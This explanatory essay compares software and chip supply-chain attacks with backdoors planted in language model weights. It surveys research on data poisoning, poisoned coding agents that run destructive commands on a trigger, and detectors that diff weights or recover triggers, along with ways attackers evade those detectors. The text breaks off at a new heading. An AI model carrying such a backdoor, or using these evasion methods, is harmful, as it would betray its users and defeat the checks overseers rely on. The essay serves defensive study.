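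In the ShadowHammer attack of 2018, hackers added malicious code to an old version of ASUS's update program and distributed it from ASUS's own servers. They changed the program after ASUS had built it, but the altered file had a valid ASUS signature, so they must have been able to use the company's signing certificates. The program did further harm only on about 600 computers, which it identified by their network cards' addresses.

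In 2020, malware on the build server of the software company SolarWinds swapped one source file while the Orion program was compiling, then restored the original, so anyone reading the stored source code would have found it clean. SolarWinds signed the resulting updates, and up to about 18,000 customers installed them.

Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to XZ Utils, a widely used compression library, for more than two years and became a maintainer. In February and March 2024, this person released two versions with a backdoor, and the signatures were valid because the attacker had signed the releases. Parts of the backdoor were in the public repository, disguised as test files, but the script that activated them was only in the release archives. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor after noticing that logins took about half a second too long.

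Users of model weights can't count on a clue like Freund's, because if an attacker changes the weights but not the architecture, the model still does the same amount of arithmetic per token.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Jia Tan had to win a project maintainer's trust, and the SolarWinds attackers had to break into a company's build server. To plant a backdoor in a language model before its developer signs it, an attacker may only have to publish text on the web, where developers collect much of their training data.

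Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which becomes impractical as datasets grow. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

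A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. This was meant to train the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers measured the perplexity of the model's output (how improbable the text is) with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

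The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. It worked on the largest models even though they had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 percent. If the attack had required 0.1 percent, a share used in earlier research, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

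Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. In both cases, the backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on the amount of clean data.

This is good evidence against the idea that large datasets dilute the danger. It is weaker evidence that 250 web pages could plant a *useful* backdoor in a current frontier model. Gibberish is easy to teach a model to produce and of little value to most attackers. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the filters that developers apply to the data they collect.

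Later work answers some of these doubts. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that a backdoor from poisoned pretraining data could survive all the later stages of training and make an agent run a malicious command. However, the poisoned data made up 0.1 percent of the corpus. Researchers still don't know how many poisoned documents it takes to create a harmful and durable backdoor in a large model.

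### Poisoned coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits programs on a user's computer. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 12, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead such an agent to run an attacker's code.

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the post, tests such attacks in detail. The researchers fine-tuned two small open models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on recordings of a coding agent at work. In the poisoned recordings, the trigger appears in something the agent reads, such as a file, and the agent responds with a harmful command. One payload deleted the user's workspace, another leaked every command the user typed, and a third opened the computer to remote control. The researchers also included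 the same recordings without the trigger or payload, so that the models would learn to deliver the payload only when the trigger was present.

Fine-tuning made the models somewhat worse at ordinary tasks. A short round of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and a program scores the results, recovered much of that loss and left the backdoor in place. The smaller model then averaged 35.6 percent on one benchmark, compared with 31.0 percent for the original, so a user comparing scores would have had a reason to choose the poisoned version. That version carried out the attack in 96.2 percent of trials with the trigger.

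The clean corpus held about 2,400 solved tasks. With poisoned samples equal to 10 percent of that, or about 240, the one payload tested at this level never worked in code repositories unlike those in training. It started to work at 25 percent and became reliable at 50 percent. Roughly the number of examples that was enough for gibberish was therefore not enough here, although the models, training stage and payload were all different. An attacker who slipped a few examples into another company's dataset would probably have failed in this setup, but one who runs the fine-tuning can use as many as they like and would then publish the checkpoint under their own name with a valid signature.

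### Unofficial models on public hubs

Such publishers are easy to imitate, because hubs like Hugging Face already hold huge numbers of unofficial versions of well-known models. These include quantized copies, models fine-tuned for a task, and versions from people who openly removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists fine-tuned models from hubs among the ways a backdoor could reach an agent. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher planted the same backdoor in five major open models, using one small fine-tune for each.

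The person who made an unofficial version can sign it, but the signature may establish no more than the name of an account.

Some malicious model files have reached the public, but these contained malware, such as code in a pickled checkpoint, which Microsoft distinguishes from hidden behavior in the weights. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about a hundred models with malware on Hugging Face, some of which may have been researchers' own tests.

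As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a case of a released model with a maliciously planted triggered behavior in its weights. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft hadn't seen its Lazarus technique in use, which leaves open whether anyone has used other methods.

The closest case to a suspected backdoor in model weights resembles the ProASIC3 dispute. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote insecure code more often when a prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training than deliberate. An investigator can ask a chip's maker what a circuit is for, but even an honest model developer might not know why a model behaves this way.

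### The cases by point of entry

| Case | Where the change entered | Signature | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProASIC3 (purpose disputed) | Chip design | No help; the flaw is below the bitstream | Testing undocumented commands, as the researchers did |
| Supermicro (unconfirmed) | Board manufacture, as alleged | Could have stayed valid | Comparing each board with its design |
| Equation Group | The victim's computer | Many drives required none | A signature check in the drive |
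| Juniper ScreenOS | The maker's source code | Valid | Review of every change to the code |
| ASUS ShadowHammer | After the build, with access to signing | Valid | Comparing signed files with ASUS's build records |
| SolarWinds | Build server | Valid | An independent rebuild from the stored source |
| XZ Utils | Release archive, through a maintainer | Valid | Comparing the archive with the repository |
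| Malware in model files | Usually the uploader | Valid if the uploader signs | Malware scans; formats without code |
| Poisoned web text (experiment) | Training data | Would be valid | Data filtering, if it recognizes the poison |
| Poisoned coding agent (experiment) | Fine-tuning by the publisher | Would be valid | Inspection of the fine-tuning data; perhaps an audit of the weights |
| Lazarus (experiment) | Stored weights | Fails if the developer signed earlier | A hash check before loading |

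In four of the five attacks on firmware and software, a signature check would have accepted the malicious version. That count understates how much signing helps, because the five attacks are famous partly for getting past defenses that stop simpler ones. An intruder who gives up because he can't forge a signature leaves no incident to write about. If vendors had dropped signatures in response to SolarWinds, attackers could have gone back to replacing files in transit, which is far easier than breaking into a build server.

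Most model weights are closer to the hard disks of 2015 than to Orion, because few publishers sign them and few users check. An attacker who can write to the storage that holds the weights can therefore add a backdoor without touching the training data. Signing would close that route with little effort. The software cases suggest that determined attackers would then target the data, the training machines and the people with access to the keys. Those routes work in the experiments with models.

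Although the signatures were valid, most of these attacks could have been exposed without anyone having to understand the malicious code. SolarWinds and XZ Utils each had a clean version of the code to compare with the release, and ASUS presumably had records of what it had built. At Juniper, the source itself had been changed, so comparing the release with it would not have revealed the attack. This matters for models because poisoned training data is closest to the Juniper case.

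Known incidents cannot show how common each route is, because undetected cases are missing from the record. A change made after signing fails the next signature check, but people find a change made before signing only if they review the right code or investigate a symptom such as the half-second delay Freund noticed. The record therefore probably understates how often attackers get in before signing, by an amount nobody can estimate.

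The lack of confirmed backdoors in released models is similarly hard to interpret. Few people have searched for them, and the available audits miss many even in experiments. Attackers may also have had little reason to plant any so far, since they can often mislead an agent more easily by putting instructions in a web page it will read.

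## Whether there is a trusted reference to compare with

A comparison with a clean build would have exposed the SolarWinds attack without anyone having to understand the extra code. Chip examiners likewise compare a chip with its layout, because nobody can work out the purpose of each of the chip's half a million logic cells. If the chip has a different kind of gate from the layout at some position, something is wrong.

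Detecting tampering by comparison requires a trusted ("golden") reference and a clear view of the suspect item. A chip designer who distrusts the foundry has no chip known to be clean but does have the layout, so the hard part is seeing the chip in enough detail to compare it with the layout. Model weights can be read exactly, but often there is no trusted file that they should match.

### Fingerprints from a few sacrificed chips

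Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) proposed a way to check a batch of chips while destroying only a few. Gates use power when they switch, so the extra gates of a trojan can leave a trace in a chip's power use even if the payload never activates. The procedure goes like this:

1. The examiner takes a few chips from the batch, runs the same inputs through each and records its power use. Temperature and electromagnetic emissions can serve too.
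2. The examiner combines the recordings into a fingerprint, which describes the normal signal and how much it varies between chips.
3. The examiner takes these chips apart layer by layer and compares them with the original design. If they are clean, the fingerprint is valid.
4. The examiner records the remaining chips and uses statistical tests to find any that don't fit the fingerprint.

Two kinds of noise can hide a trojan's power draw. *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, explains that averaging many recordings of one chip removes measurement noise but not process noise, the small physical differences between chips of the same design. Suppose clean chips draw 100 milliwatts, give or take 5 percent, and a trojan adds 0.1 milliwatts. Averaging will not reveal the trojan in the total, because a clean chip might draw 104 milliwatts.

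The examiner therefore looks for a combination of measurements on which all clean chips agree. In a simplified case, process noise scales the whole signal up or down, and clean chips always draw twice as much power at one moment as at another:

| Chip | Moment 1 (mW) | Moment 2 (mW) | Moment 1 − 2 × moment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean chip A | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Clean chip B | 105 | 52.5 | 0 |
| Suspect | 98 | 49.1 | −0.2 |

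The suspect's power use is ordinary at both moments, but the last column shows that it is different. Real process noise is less regular, so the researchers used a statistical method to find such combinations.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the idea on simulated encryption circuits with process noise of up to 7.5 percent and trojans of various sizes. They could detect trojans between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth the size of the main circuit. They warned that finding smaller ones in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require engineers to design chips differently. In a chip with 100 million transistors, a ten-thousandth is still 10,000 transistors, which is plenty for a trojan.

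Later researchers tried to do without the sacrificed chips. One method in the UNM lecture measures how long signals take to cross a circuit, averages the times over many chips and compares the averages with a simulation of the design. Averaging cancels random differences between chips but not the effect of a trojan present in every chip. In *Golden-Free Hardware Trojan Detection with High Sensitivity Under Process Noise* (2017), Hoque, Narasimhan and colleagues aimed to detect trojans without any golden chip. Methods of this kind can compare one region of a chip with another, which cancels the process noise they share. The examiner still needs the design to know which regions should behave alike.

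### Forty changes in 3.4 million cells

Photographs can reveal much smaller changes than power measurements can. Puschner and colleagues milled and photographed four chips to test how reliably such images would expose a difference from the layout. They couldn't build trojans into finished chips, so Thorben Moos, who had designed the chips, altered the layout files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. His colleagues then had to find the mismatches without knowing what or where they were.

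Each chip differed from the altered layout in ten places. In four, the chip contained a logic cell where the layout had only filler, which has no logical function. In the other six, it contained a different logic cell from the one in the layout. The team's software lined up images of the chip with the layout and cut out every cell. Where the layout had filler, the software looked for vias, the connections between layers, which show up as bright dots in logic cells. Elsewhere, it compared each cell with a picture of another cell of the same type.

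The four chips came from successive generations of manufacturing, named by a length in nanometers (nm) that shrinks with each generation:

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Changes missed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
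| Unchanged cells wrongly flagged | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and wrongly flagged 517 cells, or 0.015 percent of the total. That false-positive rate is more than 600 times lower than the Lazarus detector's 9.7 percent, although one counts cells and the other whole models. Changed cells were so rare that only about 7 percent of the 554 flags were correct, but 554 pictures are few enough for a person to look at.

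Puschner and colleagues' result depends on their assumption that every step before manufacture is free of trojans. If someone had put a trojan into the layout, the chip would have matched the layout, and comparing the two would not have revealed the trojan.

### Cells with opposite logic that look alike

Moos chose his changes at random, but an attacker would choose replacements that are hard to see. In March 2026 Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images to find out which cells an attacker could swap unnoticed.

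For each cell type, they aligned 50 examples and kept the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed dust and blur. They then compared every pair of cells with the same width but different functions, because an attacker can swap those without disturbing the rest of the layout. The similarity score is the share of vias that match. In one of their examples, 12 of 16 vias match, which gives 0.75.

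Five pairs in the 28-nanometer chip had identical patterns, with a score of 1. The 90- and 40-nanometer chips each had one such pair. The 65-nanometer chip had none, but its closest pair scored 0.97. Nearly all the look-alikes were logical opposites, such as an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when they are the same. Another example is an inverter, which flips a signal, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged.

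The cells themselves look more alike in the 28-nanometer chip, the newest of the four generations, where their average similarity was 0.5, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 in the others. Better microscopes would therefore help less than the earlier team had hoped.

To show what an attacker could do with such pairs, the researchers altered the design of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping three cells in a 65-nanometer version, or two in a 28-nanometer version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, so any program could read protected memory. They didn't manufacture these chips. This trojan has no trigger, so it would become obvious as soon as a program did something forbidden. A version with a trigger would need many more swaps.

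A simple remedy is for the designer to tell the layout software not to use the nine cell types that make up the five identical pairs. In the 28-nanometer processor, this increased the area by 0.013 percent and power use by 0.022 percent. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would look different from every cell in the design. The new similarity measure also found all 24 replaced cells in the original test, including the three that Puschner and colleagues had missed, but it wrongly flagged more than 5,000 cells in the 65-nanometer chip. This check does not cover changes to the chemical doping of individual transistors.

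The designer can solve the problem of look-alikes because they choose the chip's building blocks. Model weights don't have look-alikes. An examiner can always distinguish a weight of 1 from a weight of 1.1, but doesn't know which value is correct.

### Subtracting one model from another

If a customer expects to receive the developer's exact file, comparing hashes is enough. The harder case is a fine-tuned model, which is supposed to differ from the original. An examiner can subtract the original's weights from the suspect's, matrix by matrix:

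ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference)

If somebody has edited seven neurons in an otherwise unchanged model, as in the Lazarus attack, ΔW is zero everywhere except at those neurons, so the edit is trivial to find.

Ordinary fine-tuning removes this advantage. Bulut's full fine-tunes each trained 100 million weights. Most of the resulting changes serve the legitimate task, and nothing marks the ones that serve a backdoor. In the small network with six weights, fine-tuning might raise one weight to 1.1 for the legitimate task and lower another to 0.9 for a backdoor, but the examiner would see only +0.1 and −0.1.

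Different clean fine-tunes also tend to produce similar patterns. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how strongly ΔW acts on each token in a model's vocabulary. The scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what this measurement picks up comes from the base model. The examiner therefore needs the original model and some idea of how a clean fine-tune usually changes it.

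The best reference would be a clean version of the same fine-tune, but a customer who already had that wouldn't need the suspect one. In an earlier pilot, Bulut gave an LLM pairs of models, one fine-tuned with a backdoor and one without, and the LLM picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it had to judge each model alone, it flagged only 2 of the 17.

### A written brief as the specification

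Bulut's later experiment used the brief in place of the clean version. The LLM caught 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes but no LoRA adapters. Both results come from how the script turns a weight change into the page that the LLM reads.

A language model stores a list of numbers, or vector, for each token. The script takes the vector eₜ of a token t and feeds it through one component of the last layer, first with the suspect's weights and then with the original's. The difference is

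dₜ = f(eₜ; suspect) − f(eₜ; original)

The script then multiplies dₜ with the vector of every other token to give each one a score. A high score means the fine-tuning pushes the model toward that token where it would normally write t. The main backdoor replaced the address billing.northwind.test with billing.northwind.invalid. On the page the LLM read, one row listed "invalid" as the token the fine-tuning promoted most strongly in place of "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes made for comparison had "invalid" among the top five tokens for "test".

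This change was not unusually large. It scored 9.9 relative to the clean fine-tunes, whose own top rows scored between 5.8 and 14.2. The row stood out for its meaning, because a new ending on a web address would send data somewhere else. Whether that is an attack depends on what the customer ordered.

Bulut therefore had the LLM judge each backdoored model under two more briefs. The LLM flagged 1 model, down from 40, when the brief allowed exactly this change, and 42 when it allowed a change to some other address. It was correct under all three briefs for 39 models. The same weights were malicious under one brief and acceptable under another, so examining the weights alone could not have given the right answer in both cases.

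Results for other hidden changes varied widely:

| Hidden change | Models flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirect to .invalid, 22% of training examples poisoned | 15 of 16 |
| The same, 11% poisoned | 14 of 15 |
| The same, 4% poisoned | 11 of 16 |
| Redirect to .localhost, which the page wasn't designed for | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another server | 6 of 15 |
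| Harmful changes that a different LLM proposed | 2 of 16 |
| Harmless hidden rules, such as renaming a variable | 0 of 16 |

The adapters changed only the model's attention matrices, so the most informative part of the page, which describes a different component, was blank. Bulut treats this as a limitation of the page, not as evidence that nobody can read adapters.

The experiment is also better evidence for the page than for the LLM. A short script that looked for new words in web addresses also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, but it wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones, while the LLM wrongly flagged 7. Across all the tests, the LLM's advantage in accuracy was not statistically significant. In a small trial on a billion-parameter model, the LLM flagged all 9 backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones.

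Bulut's main brief explicitly prohibited changes to where requests go, which is what the backdoor changed. A customer who hadn't thought of that threat might have written a brief that didn't help reveal the backdoor.

### Recovering the trigger

Khilar looked for the trigger instead of the payload. The test models answered questions about capital cities. Sometimes the user suggested a wrong answer, which the models were supposed to correct. The poisoned training data taught them to agree with the user whenever the question began with a certain phrase, such as "Quartz ledger:".

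If fine-tuning has taught a model to watch for a token, the early matrices that read this token should have changed in a way that affects it more than usual. For each token k, Khilar measures

σ(k) = ‖ΔW · xₖ‖

where xₖ is the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer and ‖ ‖ is the length of the result. The measurement doesn't require running the suspect model, because xₖ comes from the trusted original. Since clean fine-tunes also produce high values for some tokens, Khilar compares each value with the token's mean μ and standard deviation s in comparisons between clean fine-tunes:

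z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Suppose one token has σ = 5.0, and its clean values average 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z is an unremarkable 0.5. Another token has σ = 2.0, and its clean values average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its z is 6, so it is the suspicious one despite its lower raw value. On three designs that Khilar tested both ways, the standardized values always identified the trigger, while the raw values never did.

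The method takes each token's highest z in the early layers and returns the top word-like token. For "Quartz ledger:" it returned "ledger", out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure before running the main tests, then tried increasingly well-informed attackers:

| Attacker | Part of the trigger recovered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning | 14 of 14 |
| Leaves the first six layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
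| Does the same, then retrains those layers on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Leaves the first thirteen layers unchanged, then adds plausible-looking changes to them | 0 of 16 |
| Trains against the statistic | 0 of 8 |

In the last row, the attacker adds a penalty to the training objective:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · Σ‖ΔW · x_trigger‖²

Training then adjusts the weights to implement the backdoor while keeping the trigger's σ low, and a larger λ strengthens the penalty. Khilar tried four values of λ on two triggers. The backdoor worked every time, and the model's accuracy on normal questions didn't change, so the evasion had no drawback for the attacker.

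In all eight of these models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method measures. A list of the top candidate from each place would have included it, but Khilar hasn't measured how often such lists would raise false alarms on clean models. An attacker could presumably also train against the longer list.

The tests covered one artificial task and models of up to half a billion parameters, with 12.5 percent of the training examples poisoned. Even so, they suggest that clean fine-tunes are a weaker reference than a chip's layout. The layout specifies which cell belongs at every position, so any deviation is evidence against the foundry. Clean fine-tunes show only what is statistically normal, and an attacker who knows the test can train a backdoored model to look normal.

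### A trigger without a backdoor

Recovering a phrase doesn't prove that it activates anything. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared several ways of finding what fine-tuning has changed. They planted five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter model. For each backdoor, they also trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

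One of their methods also searches for the trigger in the weights. It ranked the trigger first or second for some of the backdoors, but ranked it just as high in the controls. The method had found a phrase that the model had learned to recognize, whether or not the phrase did any harm. Khilar had guarded against this by training each model on similar harmless phrases as decoys. But the method still returned the trigger for one of Khilar's models that had lost its backdoor during later training. The examiner therefore has to run the model to check a candidate trigger.

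The best weight-based method in the comparison searched for the payload, and in 11 of 12 settings its top ten tokens included a word that described the backdoor's behavior. Comparing the backdoored and original models' outputs on ordinary text worked equally well at first, but stopped working once Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the backdoored model to behave like the original whenever the trigger was absent.

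Reordering the neurons could hide a backdoor from the weight-based methods. In the small network, w₁₁ is 1.1 and the other weights are 1. If someone swaps the two middle neurons, w₁₁ becomes 1 and w₁₂ becomes 1.1. The output is the same for every input, but two weights now differ from the original. In a large model, reordering could fill ΔW with differences that don't affect the output. An examiner could probably match up the neurons again, and someone fine-tuning honestly has no reason to reorder them, so the reordering might itself arouse suspicion. No method in the comparison withstood both kinds of evasion.

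### When the original is missing or infected

All these methods assume a clean original. Suppose poisoned web text has already planted a backdoor in the base model. Write its weights as W + B, where B is the backdoor's contribution, and let F be the change from later fine-tuning. Then

ΔW = (W + B + F) − (W + B) = F

Comparing a model with an earlier version won't reveal a backdoor that is in both. Chip examiners have the same problem when a trojan is already in the layout they compare the chip with, but a chip designer can at least check the layout against the code it came from. A base model has no earlier version except the random numbers its training started from, and subtracting those leaves essentially the whole model to explain.

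If an examiner compared the suspect model with another developer's, the two would answer many harmless questions differently, and the examiner would have to explain each difference. The examiner could instead train a set of clean models as a reference. Khilar cites the conclusion of TrojAI, the US research program on backdoored models, that weight analysis "performs best on smaller models when reference sets are available". Few organizations could afford to train even one clean counterpart to a frontier model.

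That leaves comparisons within the model. The Lazarus detector, for example, looks for neurons with unusual weights. But an unusual part is only suspicious if somebody knows that it has no legitimate purpose.

### A circuit that nobody designed

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described an FPGA circuit that no human had designed. It had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one, using at most 100 of the chip's cells and no clock, the signal that normally keeps the parts of a circuit in step. A computer generated 50 random configurations and loaded each onto a real FPGA. It scored how well each one separated the tones, then bred new configurations from the best, with random changes. After several thousand generations, the circuit could reliably tell the tones apart.

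Thompson knew every bit of the configuration but couldn't tell from it how the circuit worked. About two thirds of the 100 cells were unnecessary. A few others had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he disabled them. The circuit apparently relied on physical effects inside that particular chip, and it worked less well when he loaded the same configuration into another part of the chip.

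If engineers had designed a chip, cells that influence its output without being connected to that output would be good evidence of a trojan. Thompson's circuit had such cells, but they were part of the solution. A list of gates couldn't show whether the cells belonged there, because there was no design to compare them with.

The only specification for Thompson's circuit was the score, which covered just two tones. If the circuit had given a strange output at 5 kilohertz, nobody could have called that a fault or a backdoor, because nobody had decided what it should do at that frequency. Neural networks have a similar gap. Training rewards good outputs on the training examples but doesn't specify what the network should do on other inputs. Weights are easier to study than Thompson's circuit in one respect. Their behavior doesn't normally depend on the physics of one particular chip, so an examiner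 can reproduce it on another machine.

### Flaws that nobody planted

On inputs its training examples don't cover, a model can behave in ways that look exactly like a backdoor. Researchers in the TrojAI program use the term "natural trojans" for inputs that reliably make a clean model misbehave, although nobody planted a backdoor.

In 2019 Eric Wallace and colleagues tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Adding the word "nobody" to the start of the second sentence cut accuracy from about 90 percent to less than 1 percent on pairs where the second sentence did follow from the first. In the training data, "nobody" had appeared mostly in sentences that contradicted the first one, and the models had learned to treat the word as a sign of contradiction.

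If an attacker had planted those sentences, the training data and the weights could have been exactly the same. No test of the finished file could then distinguish the attack from the accident, because they would differ only in intent. Without records of who supplied the data and why, an examiner cannot tell planted behavior from accidental behavior, at least for backdoors that ordinary training data could also have produced. A conspicuous edit like Lazarus is different, because training is very unlikely to produce it by chance.

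Most users are asking only whether the behavior could harm them. They can often answer this with a partial specification, a rule that should hold for every input. For example, generated code may contact only the addresses named in the task. Bulut's redirect breaks this rule whether an attacker planted it or the model learned it from careless examples. A hidden behavior that renames a variable doesn't break the rule, even though somebody planted it.

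Partial specifications work best for actions that a user can describe exactly, such as sending data or deleting files. They are less useful when the right output is a matter of degree. For example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when prompts mentioned certain political subjects. An examiner can measure that difference but has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

The choice of specification also affects how researchers should count a detector's errors. If a scanner flags a clean model because of a natural trojan, a benchmark for planted backdoors will record a false positive. But a company about to deploy the model might want the warning, since an attacker who discovers the flaw can use it too.

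## Whether a rare trigger can be found by testing or search

A company may know what its model must never do, such as send customer data to an unknown address, but not know which input would make the model do it. The simplest way to find out is to try inputs until one causes that behavior. Whether this can work depends on how many possible inputs there are.

Suppose a hardware trojan activates when a 64-bit value inside a chip, such as a memory address, equals a number the attacker chose. There are 2⁶⁴ possible values, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At a billion per second, a tester would need about 585 years to try them all. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible three-token phrases. That is far fewer, but a model takes much longer to respond than a circuit. At 1,000 prompts per second, the search would take almost 4,000 years.

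Model testers can save some of this time by trying many phrases in each prompt. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that a trigger's position in the prompt makes little difference. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 998 overlapping three-token phrases, so about 125 billion prompts could cover every possible three-token phrase. At the same rate, that would take four years, though long prompts are slower to process and the other 997 phrases might interfere with the trigger. A fourth token in the trigger would make the search 50,000 times longer.

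### What ordinary tests check

Functional tests check whether a product does its job, so they mostly use inputs the job involves. Even a million random 64-bit values have about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of including a particular 64-bit trigger. A benchmark of 10,000 questions with 100 tokens each contains about a million three-token phrases, less than one in 100 million of those possible. People wrote the questions in ordinary language, so an attacker can easily choose a phrase that doesn't appear in them.

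Chip makers derive their factory test inputs from the clean netlist, usually to catch particular manufacturing defects such as a wire stuck at 0 (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015, *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST*). These inputs may be much worse at catching trojans.

Becker and colleagues designed a trojan that passes the self-test many security chips run at power-on. In this test, the chip feeds pseudo-random inputs to a circuit, compresses all the outputs into a short signature, typically 32 bits long, and compares it with the expected one. Wrong outputs have a 1 in 2³² chance of giving the right signature. An attacker who knows the test inputs can therefore simulate variants of the trojan, about two billion on average, until one produces the expected signature. The trojan made a random number generator's 128-bit output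 depend on only 32 random bits, yet the generator still passed every test of randomness.

Dubrova and colleagues propose making the test inputs depend on a key that the owner programs into the chip after manufacture, so the attacker can't prepare for the test. Public benchmarks have the same weakness as the original self-test, because an attacker can run a backdoored model on the questions before releasing it.

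### How hardware researchers narrowed the search

A chip tester who has the netlist can favor inputs that are more likely to activate a trigger. A trigger is often rare because it combines several internal signal values that are each somewhat rare. MERO (Multiple Excitation of Rare Occurrence), which Chakraborty and colleagues published in 2009, uses simulation to find signals that seldom take one of their two values. It then changes random test inputs one bit at a time and keeps the changes that put more of these signals into their rare state. It stops once each signal has been in that state many times, for example 1,000.

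Suppose a trigger needs four independent signals to be in their rare states at once, and each is in its rare state in 1 percent of random tests. All four will coincide in about one test in 100 million. If MERO's tests raise each signal's rate to 10 percent, they will coincide in about one test in 10,000, and the tester doesn't need to know which four signals the attacker combined. With MERO, Chakraborty and colleagues detected at least as many trojans as with random tests, using about 85 percent fewer tests. But even at 10 percent per signal, a trigger that combines 16 signals would need about 10¹⁶ tests.

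Unused circuit identification, which Hicks and colleagues proposed in 2010, looks for logic that a design's own tests never exercise. If a signal had the same value as one of its inputs throughout the tests, a wire could replace the logic between them without changing any test result. That logic may be a trojan, or a legitimate feature that the tests didn't cover. A year later, Sturton and colleagues, including two of the method's inventors, built malicious circuits that it didn't flag.

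FANCI, by Waksman and colleagues (2013), analyzes the logic directly, so its results don't depend on the quality of anyone's tests. For each input, it estimates a control value, the share of cases in which flipping that input changes the output. In y = a AND b, flipping a changes y only when b is 1, so the control value of a is 1/2. In a circuit that compares 64 bits with a secret number, flipping one bit changes the output only if the other 63 match, so the control value is 1/2⁶³. Logic without a trojan rarely has inputs with such low control values, so FANCI can flag the comparison without finding the secret number.

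In 2014 Zhang and colleagues responded with DeTrust, a way of designing trojans that such checks miss. FANCI examines the logic between one set of memory elements and the next. DeTrust spreads the trigger condition over several clock cycles and stores partial results between them, so each piece of logic looks ordinary on its own. A piece that compares only four bits has a control value of 1/8, which is common in trojan-free circuits, but the complete trigger is as rare as before. A defender could examine several cycles together, but that takes much more computation, and the attacker could spread the condition further.

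FANCI had done very well on a public collection of trojans, but the designers of those trojans hadn't tried to evade it. Its score was therefore little evidence of how it would do against an attacker who has the detector and keeps changing a trojan until it passes.

### Following gradients to a trigger

A guess that matches 63 of the 64 secret bits produces the same response as a guess that matches none, so a chip tester can't tell whether a guess was close. With a neural network, the tester usually can. If a patch of pixels resembles the trigger, the network may become slightly more confident in the attacker's label, and the gradient shows how to change each pixel to increase that confidence further. Trigger inversion uses this gradient to search for triggers.

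Neural Cleanse (2019), by Bolun Wang and colleagues, is the detector that Hong and colleagues evaded with large triggers. It combines an image x with a pattern p, using a mask m that determines how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

For each label t, it adjusts the mask and the pattern to minimize

loss(model(x′), t) + λ · |m|

The first term is small when the model labels the altered images t, and the second is small when the mask covers few pixels. The examiner then compares the masks. If nine of the ten digits need patches of 40 to 60 pixels and the digit 7 needs only four, somebody has probably planted a shortcut to 7.

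Searching for a trigger is harder in a language model than in an image classifier. A pixel's brightness can be changed gradually but a token can't, so a gradient points toward combinations of numbers that correspond to no word. The payload could also be any text, whereas a digit classifier has only ten possible payloads.

### Nearly twenty thousand test models

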